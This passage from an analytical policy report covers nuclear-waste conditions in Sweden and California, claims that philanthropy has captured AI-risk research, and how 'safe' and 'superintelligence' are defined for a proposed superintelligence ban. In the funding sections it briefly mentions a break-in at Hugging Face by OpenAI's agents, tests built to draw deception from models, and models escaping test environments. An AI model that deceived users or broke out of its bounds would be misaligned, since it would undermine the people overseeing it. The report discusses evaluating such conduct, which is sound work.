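*SKIs och regeringens ställningstaganden till SKBs forsknings- och utvecklingsprogram* (Löfgren and Andersson, 1998) describes the plan. The fuel would cool at the power plant for at least six months and then in a central pool for up to ten years. A French plant would reprocess it, melt the remaining waste into glass and seal the glass in stainless steel. Sweden would take the glass back and store it for at least 30 more years. In 2020 at the earliest, workers would enclose it in lead and titanium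 and place it 500 metres down in granite, packed in sand and clay. Radioactive material could reach the surface mainly through groundwater, so the layers were meant to keep water out or slow the material down. KBS calculated that even under its most pessimistic assumptions, people living nearby would receive less radiation from the waste than from natural sources.

The government asked Rydberg and an American professor, J. Winchester, to agree on which parts of the plan were certain. They turned "absolutely safe" into a testable standard under which no release, now or in the future, could expose people to more than the internationally recommended dose. Rydberg thought KBS-1 met this standard, but Winchester thought too many uncertainties remained. Rydberg, who acknowledged that he had worked for both the industry and the government, reports that most other reviewers were favourable. Several,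 however, doubted that Sweden had a large enough body of rock with little groundwater moving through it.

### The rock at Sternö

The coalition couldn't agree on what the reviews meant. In September 1978 it decided to refuse permission for the time being, but to let the reactors start if further drilling satisfied SKI, the nuclear inspectorate. *Svensk kärnenergi*, a legal history from the Swedish radiation safety authority, calls this the "borehole compromise". The compromise did not hold the coalition together, and Fälldin's government resigned on 5 October.

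SKI had little geological expertise of its own, so a group of eight geologists followed the drilling at Sternö, on the south coast. Seven of them concluded that the rock was unsuitable, according to *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, an account by the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen. After debating for 12 hours, SKI's board, made up mostly of politicians, nevertheless found on 27 March 1979 that KBS-1 satisfied the Act. The vote was seven to one according to one history, but there were two dissenters according to another.

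The board approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled. *Model or Muddle?*, a critical chapter on Swedish waste policy, points out that this was why nobody had found cracks there. The board argued that the rock mattered less as long as the other barriers worked.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began the next day. Parliament responded by barring new reactors from being loaded with fuel until a referendum, although the government formally accepted KBS-1 that June. In March 1980, 58% of voters chose options that allowed 12 reactors, and 39% chose to close them all within ten years. Every option on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. Parliament set 2010 as the final date, but that year it voted 174–172 to allow new reactors, according to nonuclear.se (2019).

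In 1984 a new law replaced the Stipulation Act. It required a research programme and a disposal method that was acceptable with regard to safety and radiation protection, but no longer required absolute safety. That same year, the last two reactors received permission under it to load fuel.

### Whether Sweden read its condition fairly

The government's answer to *how* the industry would store the waste was defensible. Parliament had said it didn't want a draconian reading of the law, and no engineer can rule out every accident over 100,000 years, so a dose limit was a reasonable substitute for absolute safety. The basic design has also lasted. Sweden later gave up reprocessing and changed the canisters from titanium to copper, but it still plans to bury the waste about 500 metres down in granite, behind several barriers, including clay.

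The answer to *where* was much weaker. According to the explanatory notes, outline plans would not be enough, and undrilled rock is hardly a concrete location. The only source for the figure of seven geologists out of eight is a campaign against nuclear power, but undrilled rock would be a poor answer even if the geologists had split evenly.

Löfgren and Andersson explain in their report for SKI that later research showed crack-free rock does not exist. Groundwater moves through fractures even at great depth, and the rock mainly provides stable conditions for the canisters and clay. The geologists therefore seem to have been right about Sternö, and the board may have been right that cracks mattered less than people assumed. But if that was its reason, it should have asked for a new safety calculation based on cracked rock.

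The decision was also political in a more ordinary sense, because a refusal would have been expensive. If the Act had stopped the owners from using their reactors, the state would have owed them compensation. SKB's legal study, which reviewed several decades of licensing decisions, concluded that under the 1984 law, what is safe is a political question decided by the government rather than a court.

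Folkkampanjen also says that when officials sought opinions on the second report, they consulted only six of the 23 foreign bodies that had reviewed KBS-1 and left out the harshest critics. If so, that was an easy way to make experts seem more united. The reviews still weren't all favourable. The US National Academy of Sciences found the plan sound overall but wrote that the existence of a suitable site, "though not conclusively demonstrated, is reasonably assured". That is a sensible scientific judgement, but it doesn't show where the waste would go.

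Finding a real site took another 30 years. After protests in the village of Almunge, SKB decided to work only with communities that volunteered. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, which already had a nuclear plant. By then, researchers in Stockholm were arguing that copper could corrode in water without oxygen, which would weaken the canisters. In January 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB had resolved the doubts about copper. On the same day, the radiation safety authority recommended approval. The government granted a licence on 27 January 2022 (Regeringen, *Ansökan om tillstånd enligt lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet*, 2022). Construction began in January 2025, and SKB expects to bury the first fuel in the late 2030s, about 60 years after the government accepted that the industry had shown how and where to do it.

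### California's law and the Supreme Court

A 1976 California law bars new reactors until the state's energy commission finds that a federal agency has approved a means of disposing of high-level waste and that, in the words of LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, "there exists a demonstrated technology or means" of doing so. The law doesn't require absolute safety. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, which can overturn it. A companion law sets a similar condition for reprocessing. Both laws exempted existing plants, so Diablo Canyon, the state's last working plant, has produced waste for four decades.

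The Pacific Gas and Electric Company challenged the law, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in 1983. The federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of reactors, so the Court would have struck down a state ban based on safety. But states may decide whether a power plant makes economic sense. California argued that without permanent disposal nobody could predict the cost of storing the waste, and that a reactor might have to shut down when its storage filled up. The Court accepted that the law's purpose was economic and declined to look for a hidden motive.

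The ruling left California with a condition that is worded like a safety test but justified on economic grounds. The economics have changed since 1983. Utilities now have decades of experience storing spent fuel at their plants, and courts have made the federal government pay them more than $10 billion for failing to collect it. The cost of storage for the next few decades is therefore much easier to estimate, though the cost of permanent disposal is not. Opponents of new reactors still quote the Court's remark that estimates must wait for the federal government to choose a method, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). The committee also confirms that the energy commission has never made the required finding.

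### Yucca Mountain

In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for the waste and required it to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. The Energy Department was supposed to compare several sites, but in 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants and little influence in Washington at the time. Nevada's governor vetoed the choice in 2002, and Congress overrode him.

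The Energy Department applied for a licence in 2008, and Nevada filed more than 200 objections. By then Harry Reid of Nevada was Senate majority leader, and Barack Obama had campaigned against the site. His administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project. The Government Accountability Office noted that the department hadn't cited technical or safety problems as its reason. After a court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to resume its review, NRC staff found that the design would meet the long-term safety standards. They still didn't recommend construction, partly because the department lacked the necessary land and water rights, and the licensing hearing never finished.

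The programme had political enemies, but it also had technical challenges, rising costs and persistent weaknesses in quality assurance, according to the Senate committee's analysis. Nevada's scientists also disputed how quickly water would move through the mountain and corrode the canisters. NRC staff disagreed with them, but a staff report isn't a decision by the commission, and the hearing would have tested the staff's conclusions.

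California's condition can be met only if Congress provides money, the Energy Department pursues a site and the NRC approves it. The state commission then has to make its finding, and the legislature has to let it stand. If each of the five had an 80% chance of doing its part, independently of the others, the chance of all five doing so would be about a third. Any of them can stop the process without believing that disposal is unsafe. Even a working repository at Forsmark wouldn't meet the condition, because a Swedish licence isn't US federal approval.

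### States that dropped the condition

Other states have repealed similar conditions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes nuclear power, counts 14 states that adopted restrictions and says that almost half have removed them in the past decade. Not all the restrictions concerned waste. Minnesota bans new reactors outright, and Rhode Island requires the legislature's approval. *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (Kaufman, 2026) lists five full repeals by March 2026: Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia and Illinois.

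New Jersey followed in April. Its old law required a disposal method approved by the NRC, which no developer could offer. The new law requires safe storage that complies with NRC rules, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). Developers can meet that requirement now because plants already store their waste. The country still has no permanent disposal site, so these states changed their laws while the problem that had justified them remained unsolved. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes the repeals mainly to rising electricity demand, climate targets and hopes of new industry.

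A study in Hawaii, however, recommended in December 2025 that the state keep its restrictions. A New York state senator also planned to propose a two-year moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

California's AB 2647 would originally have lifted the state's nuclear ban, but in the spring of 2026 legislators changed the bill to require a study instead (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026). The ban remains in place while the state assesses whether new reactors could help it reach carbon-free electricity by 2045.

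Even a study is a change from past practice. The bill's author, Lisa Calderon, said that state agencies had left new reactors out of their 2021 energy modelling because of the ban, so legislators lacked figures on what the ban might cost. Opponents called the planned study biased and wanted it to project the cost of managing waste for hundreds of thousands of years. The waste does stay hazardous for that long, but nobody can seriously estimate the cost over such a period. Opponents also complained that the study's deadline was too short, which was easier to fix, and the Senate committee's staff agreed with them on this point.

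### Deaths per unit of electricity

Supporters of nuclear power often respond to worries about waste by pointing to nuclear power's safety record. The research site Our World in Data has compiled estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
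| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but not the highest projections of future cancers from Chernobyl, which some critics put at as many as 60,000. Nuclear plants have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so counting all 60,000 would add about 0.6 to the figure. Nuclear power would then look less safe than wind or solar, but still safer than gas and far safer than coal.

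The comparison is strong evidence against replacing nuclear plants with coal. The benefit of a new reactor depends on what it would replace. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so by these averages it would prevent about 22 deaths a year if it replaced gas and almost none if it replaced solar power, although solar panels can't supply electricity at night without storage.

These figures don't answer the question in the Swedish and Californian laws, which is whether spent fuel can be disposed of safely. Operators have put almost no spent fuel into permanent disposal, so the figures don't measure how well it works, and no record could cover the 100,000 years that matter. The figures do show that waiting for an answer can lead to deaths if people burn fossil fuels in the meantime.

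### Did opponents block the solution they demanded?

Some supporters of nuclear power think that opponents created a trap by banning reactors until the country had a waste repository and then fighting the repository. This view has some merit, since the Sierra Club opposed Yucca Mountain and its California branch opposed AB 2647. A ban tied to waste makes every delay to a repository useful to anyone who wants no reactors at all. The Breakthrough Institute's *Clarifying the Record on AB 2647* adds that the ban does nothing about the waste that already exists.

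But a person can sincerely hold both positions. Someone who thinks water would carry radioactive material out of Yucca Mountain has good reason to oppose that site and to oppose making more waste until there is a better one. It would be more suspicious if a group insisted that a repository must come first but rejected every site, whatever the geology.

The most effective opponent was Nevada, which gained nothing from California's ban. Its politicians objected to receiving other states' waste and would probably have fought just as hard without California's law. Sweden's experience suggests that such resistance isn't inevitable. Forsmark's municipality could have vetoed the repository but voted for it in 2020. Unlike Nevadans, many of its residents already knew the industry as an employer.

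The ban also explains little of why California has no new reactors. Most American states never restricted them, yet the NRC authorised none in the country between 1978 and 2012. After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded expensive changes, while electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The NRC approved four reactors in 2012. The owners of two, in South Carolina, later abandoned them, and the other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmentalist who helped negotiate an agreement to close Diablo Canyon, says that no California utility has had "the slightest interest" in building at such prices, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). He is hardly neutral, and the ban itself gives utilities little reason to plan reactors,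 but the record in other states supports him.

Cost and accidents therefore probably account for most of the reactors that were never built, but the ban remains because of the politics of Yucca Mountain. The ban would matter more if reactors were cheaper, and California couldn't meet its own condition for lifting it no matter how much its scientists learned about waste.

The two laws failed in opposite ways. In Sweden, people who wanted the reactors running decided whether the condition was met, and they accepted rock that nobody had tested. California's condition depends on several institutions acting, and none of them is obliged to. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting a ban on superintelligence carry the same risk as California's, because they include strong controls on proliferation and a globally monitored development project as well as scientific agreement. A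 government that wanted the ban to last could accept everything the scientists said and still refuse to set up the project.

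## The charge that philanthropy has captured AI risk research for pessimism

Donors could keep a ban in place by deciding which scientists have jobs. Some critics think funders worried about AI catastrophe have already shaped the field that judges the risk in this way. This charge of pessimist capture assumes that a few donors paid for much of the research and policy work on AI risk, and that their funding favored people and institutions already inclined to expect catastrophe. If both are true, these experts' refusal to call a superintelligence safe would be weak evidence of danger, because many of them would have refused whether or not it was safe.

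By the earlier estimate, about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety. Suppose they were the whole expert pool, and 90% of them had to agree that a technology was safe before it could be allowed. If 5% of the other experts also doubted its safety, 58 committed pessimists could keep a safe technology banned.

### Who pays for research on AI risk

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Other donors are becoming more important to it. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts their contribution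 at over $200 million that year, across all causes.

Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, the source of several figures in the discussion of AI expertise, is receiving $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. So some of the outsiders best placed to check the developers depend on this funder.

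The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders, and its figures are often its author's best guesses. By its count, Coefficient Giving supplied just under three-quarters of the group's combined funding in 2025. Coefficient's share should fall to about 56% in 2026, mainly because two other funders are growing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may direct $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025. The list leaves out governments and AI companies' own safety teams.

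Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has funded the field for longer than most donors. His donations paid for $51 million in grants in 2024, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*.

Fortune (2020) describes Tallinn as an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where outside evaluators score applications and he makes the final adjustments. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, all from Tallinn. About 86% of that money went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

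Several participants in the debate over the Statement on Superintelligence appear in the SFF announcement. MIRI, which drafted the model treaty, was due to receive $1.6 million, and the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, $2 million. The blogger thezvi was in the group of three evaluators that recommended nearly all of MIRI's grant. Most of that grant was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. SFF uses such pledges partly to make its grantees less dependent on him.

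Tallinn sits on the board of FLI, which released the Statement. FLI's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports that FLI's revenue rose from under $0.5 million in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021, the year of Buterin's gift. FLI spent $17 million in 2024, about half of it on grants to other organisations, according to its *Finances* page. It refuses money from large technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

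The same page gives FLI's 2024 income from individual and new donors as $85,000, while its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* record $21.1 million in donor contributions. FLI says it covered the gap from its endowment. Its 2022 accounts show $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations, so perhaps a separate body now holds the endowment and passes money back. FLI should explain the difference between the two 2024 figures.

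Funding for AI safety may grow substantially. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Anthropic's flotation has made its founders and many of its staff rich enough to be among them. Some people in the field expect these donors to prefer technical research to campaigns for a pause. If they do, the new money would make the field less pessimistic.

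### What the industry spends on politics

AI companies and their investors spend heavily too, though on different things.

| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, on AI safety, security and field-building | 2025 | $351 million |
| SFF, recommended grants | 2025 | $34 million |
| FLI, all spending | 2024 | $17 million |
| AI industry gifts to political groups | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million |
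| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | January 2024 to September 2026 | About $37 million |
| Federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade groups | January to March 2026 | $20 million |

The figure for political gifts comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The two lobbying figures come from Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

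Philanthropists spend more on AI safety than the industry is known to spend on American politics, but that doesn't give them more influence over the law. Most of their money pays for research and training, while the industry's political money goes directly to elections and lobbyists. The industry also spends far more on AI research than any donor does, and it employs most of the people who have examined the strongest models.

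The industry is also divided over regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

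Their biggest fight was a New York primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much in this race, although the campaigner Brendan Steinhauser told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

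### What the critics allege

The best-known accusation is *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico that October. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He described a network that urged policymakers to put the risk of an AI catastrophe first, a focus that might crowd out other problems and help the leading AI companies. Critics feared that Congress would neglect more immediate rules that would constrain those companies.

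Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows could help write laws in which their funder had an interest. The Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowship, answered that it was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it didn't screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Even without such screening, a programme can attract people who already share its funder's worries.

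In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and sustain a community in which moral convictions and claims to knowledge have merged. Their study comes closest to a scholarly case for the second premise. It explains how shared assumptions could survive in a field, but it doesn't measure how much they have changed the field's findings.

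David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made a different accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic had supported, placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual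 revenue, so it would have been poorly suited to holding back startups.

Sacks accused a company of spreading fear for profit, and Bordelon suggested that a charity's fears might happen to suit companies. Neither claim quite describes pessimist capture. A company that used fear to burden its rivals would still want permission to sell its own superintelligence, so it would have a strong reason to help experts agree that the system was safe.

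### How well the replies work

Defenders of the field point out that many people who warn of catastrophe don't depend on these donors. Geoffrey Hinton is a good example, since he made his career in universities and at Google. The other two AI researchers named in FLI's announcement are weaker examples, because Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley have both taken money from Open Philanthropy. Better evidence comes from the AI company employees who told Axios that their employers' strongest models were unsafe to release, because developers, rather than charities, pay these employees.

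Grantees also disagree with one another. In the same round, SFF recommended grants to MIRI, which wants development halted, and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that employs Dean Ball, who attacked the Statement and its safety clause. Another $170,000 was for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University. A donor who wanted to fund only pessimists would be unlikely to fund Ball's employer. Still, a field can contain disagreement and lean one way overall. The evaluators SFF appointed to consider fairness recommended only $1.8 million of the $34 million, less than SFF had expected.

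Tallinn does have policy preferences, and his priorities include speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Buterin, FLI's largest donor, says that his gift gave him no part in its policy decisions, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. He also disagrees with its turn toward political action and regulation (Ergin, in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy*). FLI isn't following his wishes, though his money did let people with different wishes build a large organisation.

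Some of the same donors have backed the companies that build AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a board seat as part of the deal. People with shares in AI companies would lose money under a permanent ban, so greed can't explain their pessimism, but these ties lend some support to Bordelon's suspicion. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cites Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause and thinks many institutions avoid funding public campaigns for one because they don't want to lose influence with AI companies. If she is right, the donors' money has made the field more accommodating to developers.

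The last reply is that researchers were worried about AI before donors funded them. Tallinn recalls that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford. He found these people and funded them. This is a good answer to the charge that donors bribed researchers to be afraid, but it doesn't answer the charge that donors selected researchers who already were. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who counted irregular heartbeats, also held his views before drug companies funded him, and they chose him because of those views.

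### The same tests that apply to industry sponsors

Sponsors can influence a field by choosing its questions, and AI safety donors do this openly. Coefficient Giving has a team working on what people should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Such funding can make the literature lopsided even if every paper is sound, as with the research Coca-Cola funded on sedentary lifestyles.

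Methods can bias results in the same direction. A researcher who designs situations to tempt a model into deceiving people will find more deception than one who watches ordinary use. Such tests are reasonable, for the same reason that engineers load a bridge until it fails. But a panel that counted alarming results without asking how hard the researchers had looked for them would be misled. Tests designed to elicit deception are the reverse of the lenient test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

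Donors also influence who enters the field and which groups grow. They pay for training programmes, and Coefficient Giving urges its strongest grantees to ask for more money and hire more people. If a funder judges a grantee's strength partly by whether the grantee agrees with it, this could lead to the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner simulated. Applying to several funders may not reduce this risk much. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among one research group's main supporters, and all three are on the bulletin's short list.

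The donors compare well with Monsanto on honesty about authorship and results. None of the critics has produced anything like the glyphosate emails, and SFF publishes the amount, purpose and recipient of most of its grants. But Coefficient Giving has not published all of its AI safety grants, and the bulletin's author could not find the total of the unpublished ones.

The donors' motives differ from a manufacturer's as well. A tobacco company loses sales if scientists find its product dangerous, but Moskovitz doesn't lose a fortune if scientists find AI safe. His grantees might lose their funding, since a donor has less reason to spend $1 billion a year on a danger that has passed. But Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant pays for alignment research, which a funder that wanted a permanent ban would not have chosen, because it is the work most likely to satisfy the ban's safety condition.

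Suppose grantees judge as accurately as the honest experts described earlier, but half of those who privately think a technology is safe say "unsafe" to protect their funding from donors. For someone who starts out thinking danger and safety equally likely, one grantee's warning then raises the probability of danger to only 63%, compared with 94% if everyone spoke freely. One grantee's "safe" still raises the probability of safety to 83%. Company insiders under pressure showed the opposite pattern, so a legislator should give the most weight to warnings from insiders and reassurances from grantees.

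### What a study of the funding effect would need to show

Cochrane could measure the funding effect in medicine because researchers had compared thousands of sponsored and independent trials. The critics of AI safety philanthropy have offered no such comparison. Bordelon traced salaries, Ahmed and colleagues described a culture, and Sacks alleged a motive. The funding record strongly supports the first premise, at least for work outside companies and governments. The second premise, that the money selected pessimists, is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

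A study could collect papers on the same question about the same AI models, some funded by these donors and some not. People who didn't know who had funded each paper would then rate how dangerous it made the models look. About 64% of sponsored drug trials favour the product, compared with 50% of other trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, the study would need roughly 210 papers in each group.

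Researchers funded by philanthropy are hard to compare fairly with others. Those without philanthropic money often work for AI companies or rely on them, so a difference in outlook between the two groups could mean that donors make researchers too pessimistic or that companies make them too optimistic. Academics with only public funding would be a better comparison, but few of them can examine the strongest models.

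The study would also have to test whether funding makes researchers express more pessimism or the field attracts people who are already pessimistic. Researchers could record people's views before they apply for grants, then compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. SFF's evaluators already score applications numerically, which would make close cases easy to identify. If the winners later became more pessimistic than the losers, the money probably changed their views or what they felt able to say. If the two groups changed equally but both had been more pessimistic than other AI researchers from the start, the field would be attracting pessimists. Rejected applicants may leave the field, so the study would have to keep surveying them if they do.

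Even a large gap wouldn't show that the pessimists were wrong, because people who study a danger closely may have good reason to worry about it. To test whether they do, researchers would have to compare both groups' predictions with what later happened, such as how often new models deceived their users or escaped from test environments. They could do this only for systems that already exist.

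## Changing what "safe", "superintelligence" and "consensus" mean

Anyone who tests predictions about superintelligence must first decide which systems count as superintelligent, and that choice can matter more than the predictions. Definitions matter just as much when a rule requires expert consensus. Whoever drafts the rule can settle the verdict in advance by choosing what "safe", "superintelligence" or "consensus" means, even if the experts weigh every study honestly.

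### No risk, acceptable risk or no added risk

An expert who calls a product safe may mean that it carries no risk, that its risk is acceptable, or that it is no more dangerous than what people already use. American law uses the first meaning for cancer risk from food additives. The 1958 law that exempted ingredients "generally recognized as safe" also contains the Delaney Clause, which bars the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however little of it people would eat.

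Congress put a similar clause in a 1960 law on colourings, and in the 1980s the FDA tried to make an exception for two cosmetic dyes. It estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used the orange dye, the chance of even one extra case would have been just over 1%. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks. The FDA still applies the clause. In January 2025 it withdrew permission to use Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, although it said the tumours arose in a way that doesn't occur in humans.

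A general rule of this kind would ban much ordinary food. In 1990 the biochemist Bruce Ames and colleagues reported that 27 of the 52 natural pesticides tested on rodents at high doses caused cancer. Plants make these chemicals to defend themselves. Fruit and vegetables stay legal because the Delaney Clause covers only additives.

Regulators have used nearly the opposite meaning of "safe" for GM foods. In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed judging a new food by its "substantial equivalence" to a traditional one. If the two have much the same composition, assessors can treat them as equally safe. Ordinary soya beans cause allergic reactions in some people, so a GM soya bean that does the same would pass this test but fail a zero-risk one, and no experiment could resolve the disagreement because the two tests define "safe" differently.

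Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked the concept of substantial equivalence in *Nature* in 1999, arguing that nobody had defined how different a GM food could be before it stopped being equivalent, and that the concept gave companies an excuse to skip toxicological tests. The first complaint was fair. The second depends on whether assessors stop once they have made the comparison. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer developed a soya bean with a gene from the Brazil nut. Because researchers knew where the gene came from, they tested for the nut's allergens and found one, and Pioneer dropped the product. Assessors can therefore use a comparison to decide what to test. The EU ended its shortcut for substantially equivalent GM foods in 2003, in a law that described equivalence as a key step but "not a safety assessment in itself". The Philippine agencies that saw nothing particular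 to monitor in Golden Rice gave equivalence more weight than that law does.

A superintelligence has no traditional counterpart, so a developer would probably want to compare each new system with its own previous one. If regulators accepted a new model as equivalent whenever it was no more than 5% riskier than the last, every model could pass and the risk could still grow to more than two and a half times the original after 20 generations.

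### How much proof is enough

Even experts who agree on what "safe" means must decide how sure they need to be that a technology is safe. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that science alone can't settle this. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

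The dependence is easy to calculate. Suppose that wrongly approving a dangerous technology is *k* times as bad as wrongly keeping a safe one banned. Approval then makes sense only if the probability that the technology is safe exceeds

k / (k + 1).

Two scientists might agree that an AI system has a 97% chance of being safe. One thinks a false approval would be nine times as bad as a needless ban, so she requires 90% confidence and answers "safe". The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so he requires 99% and answers "not safe". A survey would record a scientific disagreement, though they differ only on how bad a false approval would be relative to a needless ban. If a false approval could end in human extinction, someone might reasonably consider it a million times as bad and require 99.9999% confidence, which no realistic programme of tests could provide.

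In 1956 Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it, without accepting or rejecting it themselves. This advice is useful, though limited, for a consensus condition, because legislators could write the required probability into the law, and experts would no longer have to guess how much the public fears each kind of error.

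But experts also make value judgements before they reach a probability, as Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides are borderline, and a pathologist who calls a borderline slide cancerous risks a false alarm, while one who calls it harmless risks missing a danger. A probability calculated from these counts already depends on dozens of such judgements. An evaluator deciding whether an ambiguous answer from an AI model counts as deception faces the same two risks. Even if legislators make the largest value judgement themselves, experts will still make some of the smaller ones.

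### What counts as superintelligence

Only systems that meet the definition of superintelligence need a finding of safety, so a developer whose system falls outside it never has to persuade an expert. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the British government told the House of Lords that the definition is still debated. The texts written so far set very different thresholds.

The highest threshold for superintelligence is in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description is in an introductory paragraph, not in the call for a prohibition, so the signatories didn't clearly commit to it. In FLI's announcement, by Hardin, a superintelligence need only outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks".

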